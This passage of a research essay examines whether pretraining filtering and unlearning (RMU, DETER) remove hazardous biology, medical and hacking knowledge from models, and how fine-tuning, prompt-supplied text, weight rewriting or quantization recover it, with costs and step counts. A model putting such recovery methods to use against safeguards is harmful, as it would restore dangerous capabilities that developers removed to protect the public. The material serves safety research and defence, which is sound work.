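Premise 1 has good support. Llama 3 avoided the stereotype when a name evoked race but not when the prompt was ambiguous. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, found a similar dependence on wording in seven newer models. They asked each model to fill in a blank with a social group. In sentences about race, the models refused 13.6% of the time when the description was negative and 3.4% when it was positive. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. When the models answered, they nearly always chose the stereotyped group, whether the description was negative or positive. Calling a Brahmin pure expresses the same hierarchy as calling a member of a low caste polluted, but the safeguards responded mostly to negative descriptions.

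However, a safeguard needs only some sign that a request is hazardous, and spotting one might take far less knowledge than carrying out the request. Orgad and colleagues, whose altered models could still recognize harm, also found that generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harmful content depend on largely separate sets of weights. But when they tried to disable ordinary factual knowledge in the same way, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model can still recognize harm after losing the relevant facts.

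### Suppressing a concept is not the same as removing facts

The experiment on Llama 3 gives little support to premise 2, because alignment training removed no facts about race. When the prompts contained names, the aligned model represented race much more strongly than the base model, with a score of −0.345 against −0.038. The aligned model had the concept but did not apply it to an ambiguous word, and 431 examples were enough to change that. *Silenced Biases* likewise describes unfair preferences that safety training hides but does not remove from the model.

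Pretraining filtering, by contrast, aims to remove facts. It may leave the general idea that a subject is dangerous, but how much of that idea survives depends on the filter. *Deep Ignorance* includes "pathogen" in its list of filter terms. The stricter version of its filter discards every flagged document, so it would drop a newspaper's warning about an outbreak if the warning contained "pathogen" and a second listed term.

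*Deep Ignorance* also suggests why results about prejudice or toxicity may not apply to technical knowledge. It distinguishes propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text, from precise knowledge, such as facts of science or engineering, and speculates that a model may need to understand a bad propensity in order to resist it. A propensity needs no precise knowledge, so a model can show it even after filtering. Stereotyping is a propensity in this sense, since pairing "black" with "revolver" takes no expertise. Precise facts come from a small part of the training data, and a model that never received them has nothing to resist. Compatibly with this, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when it targets broad domains of knowledge than when it targets narrower behaviours.

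Filtering could still cause a failure close to the one in Llama 3. The word "agent" can mean a person who sells houses, a piece of software or a chemical weapon. If a filter removes all the text in which it means a weapon, the model will learn only the harmless meanings, and a request that uses the word without explanation will look innocent. The aligned Llama 3 overlooked a second meaning that it had learned, whereas the filtered model would never have learned it. The filtered model would have no activations for that meaning to insert from a clearer prompt, so someone would have to teach it the meaning.

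### What happens when a safeguard fails?

A bank must approve or refuse every applicant, and its model will produce a score however little information it has, so withholding information doesn't prevent the bank from treating applicants unequally. Removing hazardous knowledge, by contrast, is meant to make a model unable to help with hazardous requests. If the removal works, a model that doesn't recognize such a request may try to help, but it will fail.

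Premise 3 is therefore much weaker for hazardous knowledge. The chance that a model gives dangerous help is the chance that it doesn't refuse, multiplied by the chance that its answer is usable when it doesn't. Suppose an ordinary model refuses 90% of hazardous requests and gives usable help with half of the rest, or 5% of all requests. Suppose a filtered model refuses only 60% but gives usable help with one in twenty of the rest, or 2% of all requests. The filtered model is safer, despite being much worse at refusing.

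The advantage disappears if the user can supply what the filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models can use dangerous information that appears in the prompt. If a pasted document made the filtered model in this example as capable as the ordinary one, the filtered model would help in 20% of cases, four times as often as the ordinary model. Recognition also matters when the person at risk is the user. A model's inability to help make weapons doesn't protect someone who asks how to clean a litter box and needs a warning.

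### Group membership is one bit, and a procedure is many details

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In a population split into two equal groups, a person's group membership is one bit, so a few proxies can nearly restore it, as the earlier formula for a blinded model's predictions showed.

A dangerous procedure consists of many exact details, such as quantities, temperatures and the order of the steps. Suppose it has 20 steps, and a model's knowledge of related subjects lets it get each step right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent and every step matters, the model will get the whole procedure right only about 1% of the time. Premise 4 is therefore much less plausible for a procedure than for a person's race.

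Wu's prediction becomes more plausible as models improve. With 95% accuracy on each step, the model in this example would get the whole procedure right 36% of the time, and with 99% accuracy, 82%. The prediction may therefore come true quite suddenly, after a long period in which filtering seems to work. A real attacker may also already know some of the steps or be able to find errors by testing, which would make the task easier than in this example.

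Wu's racist essay is an easy case for recovery by this measure, because the user supplies the thesis and the rest can be written in many acceptable ways. A laboratory protocol has far fewer acceptable versions, and the user is asking for the details that the filter removed.

### Proxies could help a model recognize danger

Proxies are a problem in fairness research, but they are useful for recognizing hazardous requests, which developers still want a model to do after they remove its hazardous knowledge.

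Judging whether a request is hazardous takes only a yes or no, and the request often contains many clues. The user may name a notorious poison, ask how to avoid detection or mention how many people they hope to harm. A model can learn what such clues mean from news reports and crime novels, without any technical text. So just as a model can infer race from other information after race is removed, it could still recognize hazardous requests after hazardous knowledge is removed, even if it can no longer give the exact details of a procedure.

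Suppose there are ten independent clues, each of which appears in 80% of hazardous requests and 20% of harmless ones. A model that doesn't know how to carry out any of the hazardous requests can still refuse whenever it finds seven or more clues. It will catch 88% of hazardous requests and refuse fewer than one in a thousand harmless ones.

Even this may produce many unnecessary refusals. If one request in 10,000 is hazardous, out of 100,000 requests the model will refuse about 9 hazardous ones and 86 harmless ones. People with bad intentions can also remove the clues by rephrasing their questions, whereas a loan applicant can't easily change the neighbourhood they live in.

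A more basic difficulty is that a yes-or-no answer may depend on a lot of knowledge. Nothing in the wording of the question about bleach and a litter box, for example, indicates the answer. Proxies should therefore help most with requests that sound dangerous and least with those whose danger only an informed person would notice.

This last step, from blinding to recognition, is an inference rather than an experimental result. If it is correct, a model trained without hazardous text should learn to refuse plainly worded hazardous requests about as well as an ordinary model, but should do worse when only someone who knows the subject would recognize the hazard.

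## Can a model rebuild filtered knowledge from what remains?

People who argue against removing hazardous knowledge assume that a language model will regain it, just as a model trained without data on race can infer race from postcodes. A filtered model could learn the knowledge from fragments in documents that passed the filter, infer it from related subjects, get it from a prompt or search results, or learn it in later training. Several teams have compared models trained with and without the unwanted text. Some of the filtered models showed almost no knowledge of the subject, while others lost surprisingly little.

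### How much does a filter remove?

The clearest success for filtering is in *Deep Ignorance*, which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the full corpus, and the others on versions without biology that might help someone develop a biological weapon. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.4% of those in a smaller, more specialized set used at the end of training. The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

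A model can score 46% on these questions without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The team therefore removed the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a test of 1,076 questions that presents each answer separately, so the model can't compare them, and checks which one it assigns the highest probability. On this test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but some safeguards added after training lowered scores further. Scores on subjects other than biology did not decline overall.

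Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a much smaller effect. Filtering cut their model's margin above guessing on weapons-related questions by 33%. The 9% drop in raw accuracy, from 33.7% to 30.8%, understates the effect because even total ignorance would have cut raw accuracy by only 26%. The 33% is imprecise because each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points. Shifting the two accuracies by that amount in opposite directions gives cuts from 25% to 41%.

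Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medical text, also expressed the loss in terms of computation. They estimated how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text only as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, this was about one 7,000th of the computation they had actually used when they filtered tokens, and about one 30th when they filtered documents. They call these 7,000-fold and 30-fold compute slowdowns.

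The 7,000-fold figure is probably less exact than it sounds. Rathi and Radford's largest model took about 900 times as much computation to train as their smallest. An unfiltered model with one 7,000th of the largest model's computation would be smaller than any they trained, so the estimate seems to depend on extending a trend line. Rathi and Radford also point out that measuring prediction error on medical text somewhat favors a method that directly stops models from learning to predict such text. But the exam results agree with that measure, since the filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, with no noticeable loss in science and engineering outside biology and medicine.

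### Fragments that pass the filter

The difference between 7,000 and 30 suggests that fragments matter a great deal. If a document filter keeps thousands of articles like the one on greenhouses, a model can learn some medicine from their passing mentions of subjects such as salmonella. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that picked up some basic French even though its developers trained it on English documents, a few of which quoted short passages of French.

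A stricter document filter catches more fragments but also discards more harmless text. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced the models' knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

The choice of classifier also affects what gets through, and it is hard to predict which one will work. Chen and colleagues compared six methods of detecting hazardous documents, and the most accurate was a large language model with written instructions about what to flag. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. They had measured the classifiers' accuracy on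 artificial documents, and they suspect that real web pages were too different.

Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer lowers the threshold for removal and has enough computation for training. The lower threshold catches more of the unwanted text but also removes more harmless text. They also note that some text may improve a model's medical ability without containing any medical knowledge. No classifier that looks for medical content would catch it.

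### Inference from related subjects

Even a perfect filter leaves text from which a model might work out what is missing. Treutlein and colleagues demonstrated a basic form of this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) by fine-tuning a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although this was not stated in any training example. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

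Paris is fairly easy to infer because the model already knew a great deal about the city and only had to connect it with the new name. If a filter has removed a laboratory procedure, the model has no memory of it to connect with anything. It would have to derive the steps from general principles, as the original researchers did, but without being able to run experiments.

A better test is to remove a subject completely and measure how well a model handles it using what it learned from related subjects. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, did this with models that learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of sentences. During training, a protein language model fills in hidden amino acids and learns which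 sequences are biologically plausible. Such models can help scientists design medicines, but might also help someone design a more dangerous virus, so some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data.

The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test was predicting how mutations would affect a protein. The score was the correlation between the model's ranking of the mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 across the same range of filtered models.

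So on viral proteins, the filtered models gained about 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones did, despite having no viral proteins to learn from. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. The filtered models must have learned something from the proteins of other organisms that also applied to viruses. On non-viral proteins, they gained 99% as much, so filtering did little harm there.

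Further training on permitted data restored more of the missing capability. The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same fine-tuning improved the unfiltered model, which was still 0.091 ahead afterward. On a separate set of viral proteins with no close relatives in the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning closed only 33% of the gap. A company that customizes a filtered model for harmless work could therefore restore part of the missing capability by accident.

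Knowledge transferred less between families of viruses. When the researchers removed only some families, the models did worse mainly on those families. This suggests that knowledge of one family does not easily substitute for knowledge of another, which is encouraging for developers who want a precise filter. But most of the loss in the largest model came from a single family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. Filtering hardly changed that model's predictions about mutations in the family that includes influenza.

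A filtered model's test score can rise without the model regaining the filtered knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* tried to strengthen filtering by also training models on deliberately false documents about hazardous biology. This often raised the filtered models' scores, even though false documents should not teach the right answers. The researchers suspect that the models became more familiar with biological language and better at exploiting patterns in the test. Training on true but harmless biology could raise scores in the same way.

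### Why removing every example is not enough

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why a model may be able to do a task after losing every example of it. The paper uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent.

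Suppose that someone draws a set of safe texts and a set of hazardous texts, H, independently of each other. A perfect filter then removes all of H before training. The resulting weights, Θ, depend only on the safe texts and on random choices unrelated to H, so:

I(H; Θ) = 0

The equation means only that the weights contain no information about which hazardous texts were in the sample. The model could still have hazardous knowledge. If a teacher picks 100 multiplication problems at random and locks them in a drawer, a pupil who has learned to multiply has no information about which problems were picked but can still solve all of them.

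A pupil who knows how to multiply can solve a multiplication problem they have never seen, but they can't use arithmetic to work out the names of the teacher's cousins. The theorem applies to both cases, so it doesn't establish whether a particular kind of hazardous knowledge is more like multiplication or more like a list of names. It does show that a developer has to test the model and can't assume that filtering alone has left it without the knowledge.

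### Text in the prompt or on the web

A model can use a fact it never learned in training if the fact is in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions generated from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract but trivial with it. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model.

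The questions were very easy to answer with the abstract, so the result shows only that the filtered models could find an answer in a short passage. It doesn't show that they could follow a long technical paper written for readers with the background they lacked, or combine several papers into a working plan. Those tasks would be a better test of how dangerous a filtered model is, and it might do badly at them.

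Search tools make it easier to supply the missing text, because an AI agent can look for it without the user's help. *Deep Ignorance* argues that a person with a search tool can use it directly, so the model may add little. That is true of a fact on the first page of results. The argument is less convincing when the useful material is spread across hundreds of papers, because people want agents to do that kind of searching and reading for them.

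The team also tried a safeguard, applied after pretraining, that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text. It prevented models from using the abstracts and worked well in combination with filtering. However, when the researchers both fine-tuned the models on hazardous text and supplied the abstracts, every defence they tested failed.

### Further training

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it on the text that the filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* simulated this attack by training its models on 24,453 papers related to biological threats. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge.

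Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, overstated the result when he said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" (quoted in University of Oxford, 2025). *Deep Ignorance* says that 10,000 training steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run would cost about $50 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text.

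*Deep Ignorance* notes that the WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and argues that a collection of truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. If so, filtering protects a model mainly by forcing attackers to find and select the text the developer removed. Attackers with the relevant expertise would find this easier, but they also need less help from the model.

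Protein models lack this protection because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. Restoring the largest model's ability to fill in hidden amino acids took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end Nvidia chip and cost $47 to $79. Smaller models cost even less to restore. The largest model lost a little of its ability on non-viral proteins.

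Larger models need more fine-tuning to recover filtered knowledge, which could eventually become an obstacle, but the evidence is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed fine-tuning data equal to a larger fraction of their original training data, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the fraction was smaller. Part of the reason may be that Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more, which makes a given amount of fine-tuning a smaller fraction of the total.

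Researchers have also looked for removed knowledge in Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded from its training data viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests of how well such models predict viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence. According to Scale, an AI company that took part in the study, harmful knowledge may persist in the model's inner layers, and common techniques can recover it. It is difficult to know how much the filter achieved, because nobody knows how the model would have performed without it, as Maiwald and colleagues point out about another study of Evo 2.

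Rosati and colleagues use a very small model to show how quickly recovery can happen in principle. Suppose the input X is always −1 or +1, and the correct answer is X itself. The model answers aX, where a is the only weight it uses for this task. Its training included no examples of the task, so a is still at its starting value of 0. The model therefore answers 0 for both inputs, which gives no information about the correct answer.

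The model's error on any example is ½(a − 1)², which has slope −1 at a = 0. A single training step of size 1 on one example therefore changes a from 0 to 1, after which the model answers every question correctly.

Recovery is fast because the input already arrives in the right form, and the model only has to learn to pass it on. A large model that has learned general biology may similarly have most of what it needs to learn a hazardous part of the subject. But the example only shows that fast recovery is possible. Real models have to adjust many more weights. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can slow an attack, but they argue that the absence of information can't guarantee a slower attack.

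They also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in training runs far shorter than 10,000 steps, and found that rewriting the weights in a mathematically equivalent form could eliminate or even reverse the filtered model's greater resistance to retraining. This weakens the evidence that filtering makes language models hard to retrain, but it doesn't affect the finding that the filtered models lacked the hazardous knowledge before the attack.

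### What developers have found in practice

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company decided filtering was not the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had fairly small effects on what models could do. Broader filters had mixed results, and making them work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more of their own research with tools.

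Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the account but thought it left out too much to settle the question. O'Brien asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filters, what tests it had used, whether it had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and whether it had replaced the discarded documents with harmless ones on nearby subjects. In O'Brien's own work, adding more documents on general biology had repaired most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The filtered models kept their scores on high-school and college biology but fell to near chance on hazardous questions.

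The two accounts are compatible because O'Brien's tests didn't measure the ability to help with life sciences research, which Jerry Wei worried about losing. College biology is enough for most users, but a model that helps with such research needs to know far more, and the additional knowledge is closer to what a weapons-maker would want. O'Brien suggested that registered scientists could use a separate model with the knowledge put back.

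They also had different kinds of product in mind. Anthropic runs its models on its own servers, where it can monitor requests and block dangerous ones. The developer of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) can't do this, and users can remove the model's refusal training. A filter that removes only part of a capability may still be worth having for such a developer.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried a filter on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large open-weight model. It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between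 pretraining and fine-tuning, and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81.0%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Further training with the security material therefore raised the score by 57.2 points, and removing that material lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain. The other five sixths did not depend on the removed material.

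The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. A user who needs to exploit one particular flaw would notice the difference, but one who can choose among many probably would not.

Moonshot built the new model on Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so the new model kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security. The result therefore doesn't show what filtering from the start of training would do. Moonshot wanted to avoid advancing the most dangerous hacking abilities available in open models, not to make a model that couldn't hack. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, between the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the cuts made a difference by that standard.

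### Why some filters work better than others

The main results are easier to compare side by side:

| Experiment | What the developers removed | Largest model | What the filtered model could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion parameters | Score at chance when it couldn't compare the options |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Score near chance on two medical exams |
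| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Gain 36% as much as unfiltered models from greater size |
| Chen and colleagues | Text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Medium", with no figure given | Keep two thirds of its advantage over guessing |
| Maier, on Moonshot | Security material from later stages of training | Nearly 3 trillion | Solve 81.0% of hacking tasks, down from 90.5% |

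In the experiments that varied only model size, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew as the models got larger (Rathi and Radford; Maiwald and colleagues). Moonshot's model was the largest and lost the least from filtering, but its filter differed from the filters in those experiments in so many other ways that this result can't be attributed to size.

Larger filtered models can still know more than smaller ones, even as they fall further behind unfiltered models. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models got better at predicting viral mutations as they grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Suppose that a developer trains a token-filtered model with a million times as much computation as Rathi and Radford's largest. If the slowdown stayed at 7,000, the model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with 143 times as much computation as their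 largest. It would know far more medicine than any model in their experiment. The slowdown would probably be greater at that size if the trend continued, but the experiments didn't test models nearly that large. To assess the danger, a developer needs to know how much the filtered model can do, which the gap doesn't show.

The breadth of the filter matters too. *Deep Ignorance* and Rathi and Radford both removed broad subjects. *Deep Ignorance* erred towards removing too much, while Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which the model showed no significant loss on any harmless test, which limited how much hazardous text they could remove. Their modest result therefore fits Jerry Wei's description of narrow filters. But broadening a filter has diminishing returns, at least for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues used models with 650 million parameters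 to compare a filter for viruses that infect humans with one for all viruses and their close relatives. The second filter removed 42 times as many entries, but the increase in prediction error on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large.

Whether a model can rebuild filtered knowledge probably depends most on whether the developer wants to remove facts or a skill. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* mostly ask for specific facts, such as which mutations researchers observed in a particular virus. If no document in the corpus mentions the fact, the model has little to infer it from. Hacking depends more on general programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code, noticing a wrong assumption and trying things until one works. A developer can't remove those without making the model a worse programmer.

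Moonshot's test gave the model a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint, so the model had many of the facts it needed. That resembles the version of the *Deep Ignorance* test in which the model could read the abstract, where filtering also failed. A fair comparison between biology and hacking would either give a biology model a realistic project with access to the scientific literature, or ask a coding model to recall specific flaws from memory. Filtering would probably look weaker in biology and stronger in hacking than it does now.

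Filtering can therefore keep a model from knowing specific facts until someone supplies them, but it has much less effect on skills the model can learn from harmless work. In both cases, a filtered model may be able to give dangerous help, so its developer still needs it to recognize requests for that help.

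## Does unlearning after training delete knowledge, and what happens to refusals?

Filtering training data can't remove hazardous knowledge from a model that has already been trained, so a developer who wants to remove it has to use unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety, said unlearning would remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", whereas refusal training teaches the model to withhold it. Tests since 2024 have shown that the best-known methods mostly hide the knowledge. That is bad for tamper resistance, but it might help the model recognize hazardous requests, because a model that still knows a subject may notice when a request is about it.

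### How RMU works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the research paper behind that promise, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). The method has five steps:

1. Collect forget text, such as research papers related to hazardous biology, and retain text, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles.
2. Make two copies of the model. Freeze one and train the other.
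3. Choose a layer and draw a random direction u, which stays the same throughout training.
4. On forget text, train the second copy to move its activations at that layer towards c·u, a long vector in the random direction. The number c sets its length.
5. On retain text, train the same copy to keep its activations where the frozen copy has them.

The loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, combines steps 4 and 5:

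L = E_forget[‖h(t) − c·u‖²] + α · E_retain[‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²]

Here h(t) is the trained copy's activation for a token t, and h₀(t) is the frozen copy's. Each E is an average over tokens, ‖ ‖² is squared distance, and α sets the weight given to the retain text.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers and that c·u were (6, 8). A forget token with the activation (1, 2) would contribute 5² + 6² = 61 to the loss, so training would push it far toward (6, 8). A retain token that had drifted from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9) would contribute 0.02, but setting α to 100 would raise that to 2, enough to discourage further drift.

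The random direction has no meaning within the rest of the model. The LessWrong post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* describes the activations on hazardous text as scrambled. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers process such large activations poorly. RMU produces these activations by changing weights in only three layers.

After RMU, Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP's biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on its cybersecurity questions. RMU removed about five sixths of the model's margin above guessing in both subjects. The model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but it lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The Wikipedia articles used in RMU gave little indication of which parts of those subjects to keep.

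Li and colleagues had two reasons to think that the knowledge was gone. Linear probes trained on the unlearned models' activations predicted the answers barely better than chance. The researchers also tested an early version of the method with an automated jailbreaking program, which jailbroke the original model within 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

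### Hidden or deleted?

If a probe can't recover knowledge from a model's activations, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge was deleted, especially after RMU, which works by scrambling activations. Most of the weights that held the knowledge are unchanged.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter definition of knowledge removal. Under this definition, a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if its weights are the same, apart from random variation, as they would have been if the correct answer were 1949.

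Deeb and Roger tested indirectly whether unlearning deletes knowledge or only hides it. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of different events, then retrained it on some of those facts and tested it on the others. Learning when one event happened can't teach a model when another did. If the model also recovers the facts it wasn't retrained on, it must have kept them through unlearning, and the retraining must have undone whatever was hiding them.

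The facts did come back. Deeb and Roger tried RMU and two other methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because some correct answers come from guessing. If the original scored 70% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be 61.6%, or 81% of the margin above guessing. Much of the knowledge was recoverable even when Deeb and Roger made the unlearning so strong that it ruined the model's performance on the retain questions.

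The results were different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy, which is probably close to guessing, but the third method, RMU, still failed. A developer who tests an unlearning method on recently taught facts may therefore think it works much better than it does. The retraining test also needs independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

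Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested whether unlearning worked better than refusal training. They trained one copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse questions about the hazardous subjects and compared it with two unlearned copies. All three scored between 27.9% and 29.9% on the biology questions, down from 64.4%. The researchers then used small interventions that could have taught the models little or no biology. The score of the copy unlearned with RMU rose to as much as 64.7%, and the refusal-trained copy's rose to about 57%. The other copy was unlearned with NPO, which trains a model to make hazardous answers less likely. It held up somewhat better, scoring about 53% after brief training on unrelated text. More of that training restored the knowledge in all three.

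RMU had one advantage over refusal training, which was that answers were harder to read from the model's intermediate layers. Łucki and colleagues reached 31.8% accuracy this way for RMU and 48.2% for the refusal-trained model. An attacker who can alter the RMU model can still extract as much knowledge from it as from the refusal-trained one.

A higher test score after such an intervention doesn't necessarily mean that the model can give usable help again. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a course project from the AI safety training organization BlueDot Impact, examined small samples of what two recovered models wrote. When an intervention had changed a model's answer, the explanation supported the correct option only 40% to 47% of the time, and otherwise contradicted the answer or gave no support for it. But even answers that had been right all along came with good reasoning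 only 60% to 63% of the time, so much of the confusion came from the unlearning itself.

### Unlearning that compression undoes

More recent work has found that unlearning can fail without an attacker. Before release, developers often compress a model by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Four-bit quantization rounds every weight to one of 16 values.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, applied six unlearning methods, not including RMU, to a version of Llama 3.1 and then compressed the resulting models. Where a method had caused real forgetting, compression partly reversed it, and accuracy on hazardous questions rose by up to about 7 percentage points. The methods whose effects survived compression had hardly changed the model. Across a larger set of experiments, they had lowered accuracy on the questions the model was meant to forget by only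 1.6 points on average.

Both results have the same cause. The methods spread their changes over billions of weights, and the change to each weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring rounded values. Rounding therefore erases most of the changes. Rounding adds no biology knowledge, so any that reappears must have been in the weights already.

Sadhu and colleagues designed a method that concentrates the changes in about 3% of the weights and makes each change large enough to survive rounding. Compression then lowered the hazardous score by a further 4 points. This is good evidence that the forgetting survives compression, but not yet that it survives deliberate attempts to reverse it.

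Other recent methods also improve on RMU's scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than RMU on two models. But RMU already did well on those measures in 2024, even though it hid most of the knowledge rather than removing it.

### Unlearning compared with filtering

If unlearning hides knowledge and filtering prevents a model from learning it, filtered models should take longer to retrain. Rathi and Radford tested this on models with 1.8 billion parameters by fine-tuning each one on medical text until it predicted such text as well as a model trained without any filter. The RMU model needed 13 times fewer tokens than a model pretrained with medical tokens hidden, 3 times fewer than one that received those tokens as input but was never trained to predict them, and 1.5 times fewer than one trained with document filtering.

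Before the fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. Once training began, it improved almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually. This is what one would expect if RMU had only hidden the knowledge. A developer who ranked the methods by their initial scores would have chosen the least durable one. The gap between RMU and filtering also grew with model size.

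Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression during pretraining. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the corpus by tokens, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. Gradient ascent tends to damage a model's other abilities when it is used for unlearning after training, but here the model kept learning from ordinary text between the suppression steps.

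At about 1 billion parameters, the DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone. The two experiments are easier to compare if document filtering counts as 1 in each:

| Method | Rathi and Radford | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| RMU on an unfiltered model | 0.7 | – |
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 |
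| Document filtering, then RMU | – | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, tokens visible but not trained on | 2 | – |
| Token filtering, tokens hidden | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| DETER | – | 20.4 |

The two teams disagree about how much hiding tokens helps, perhaps because they used different filters and training methods. Both found that hiding tokens resisted retraining better than RMU did.

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times as durable in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. It barely affected performance on general text. It reduced performance on biology more, but in the largest model this reduction was smaller than with token filtering or RMU.

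DETER slows retraining, but retraining a model of this size is still quick. By the end of the fine-tuning, DETER was no better than token filtering at keeping the model from answering medical questions, although it had slowed the model's progress at predicting medical text. And 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text and less than 1% of what the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used.

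### What an unlearned model does with a hazardous request

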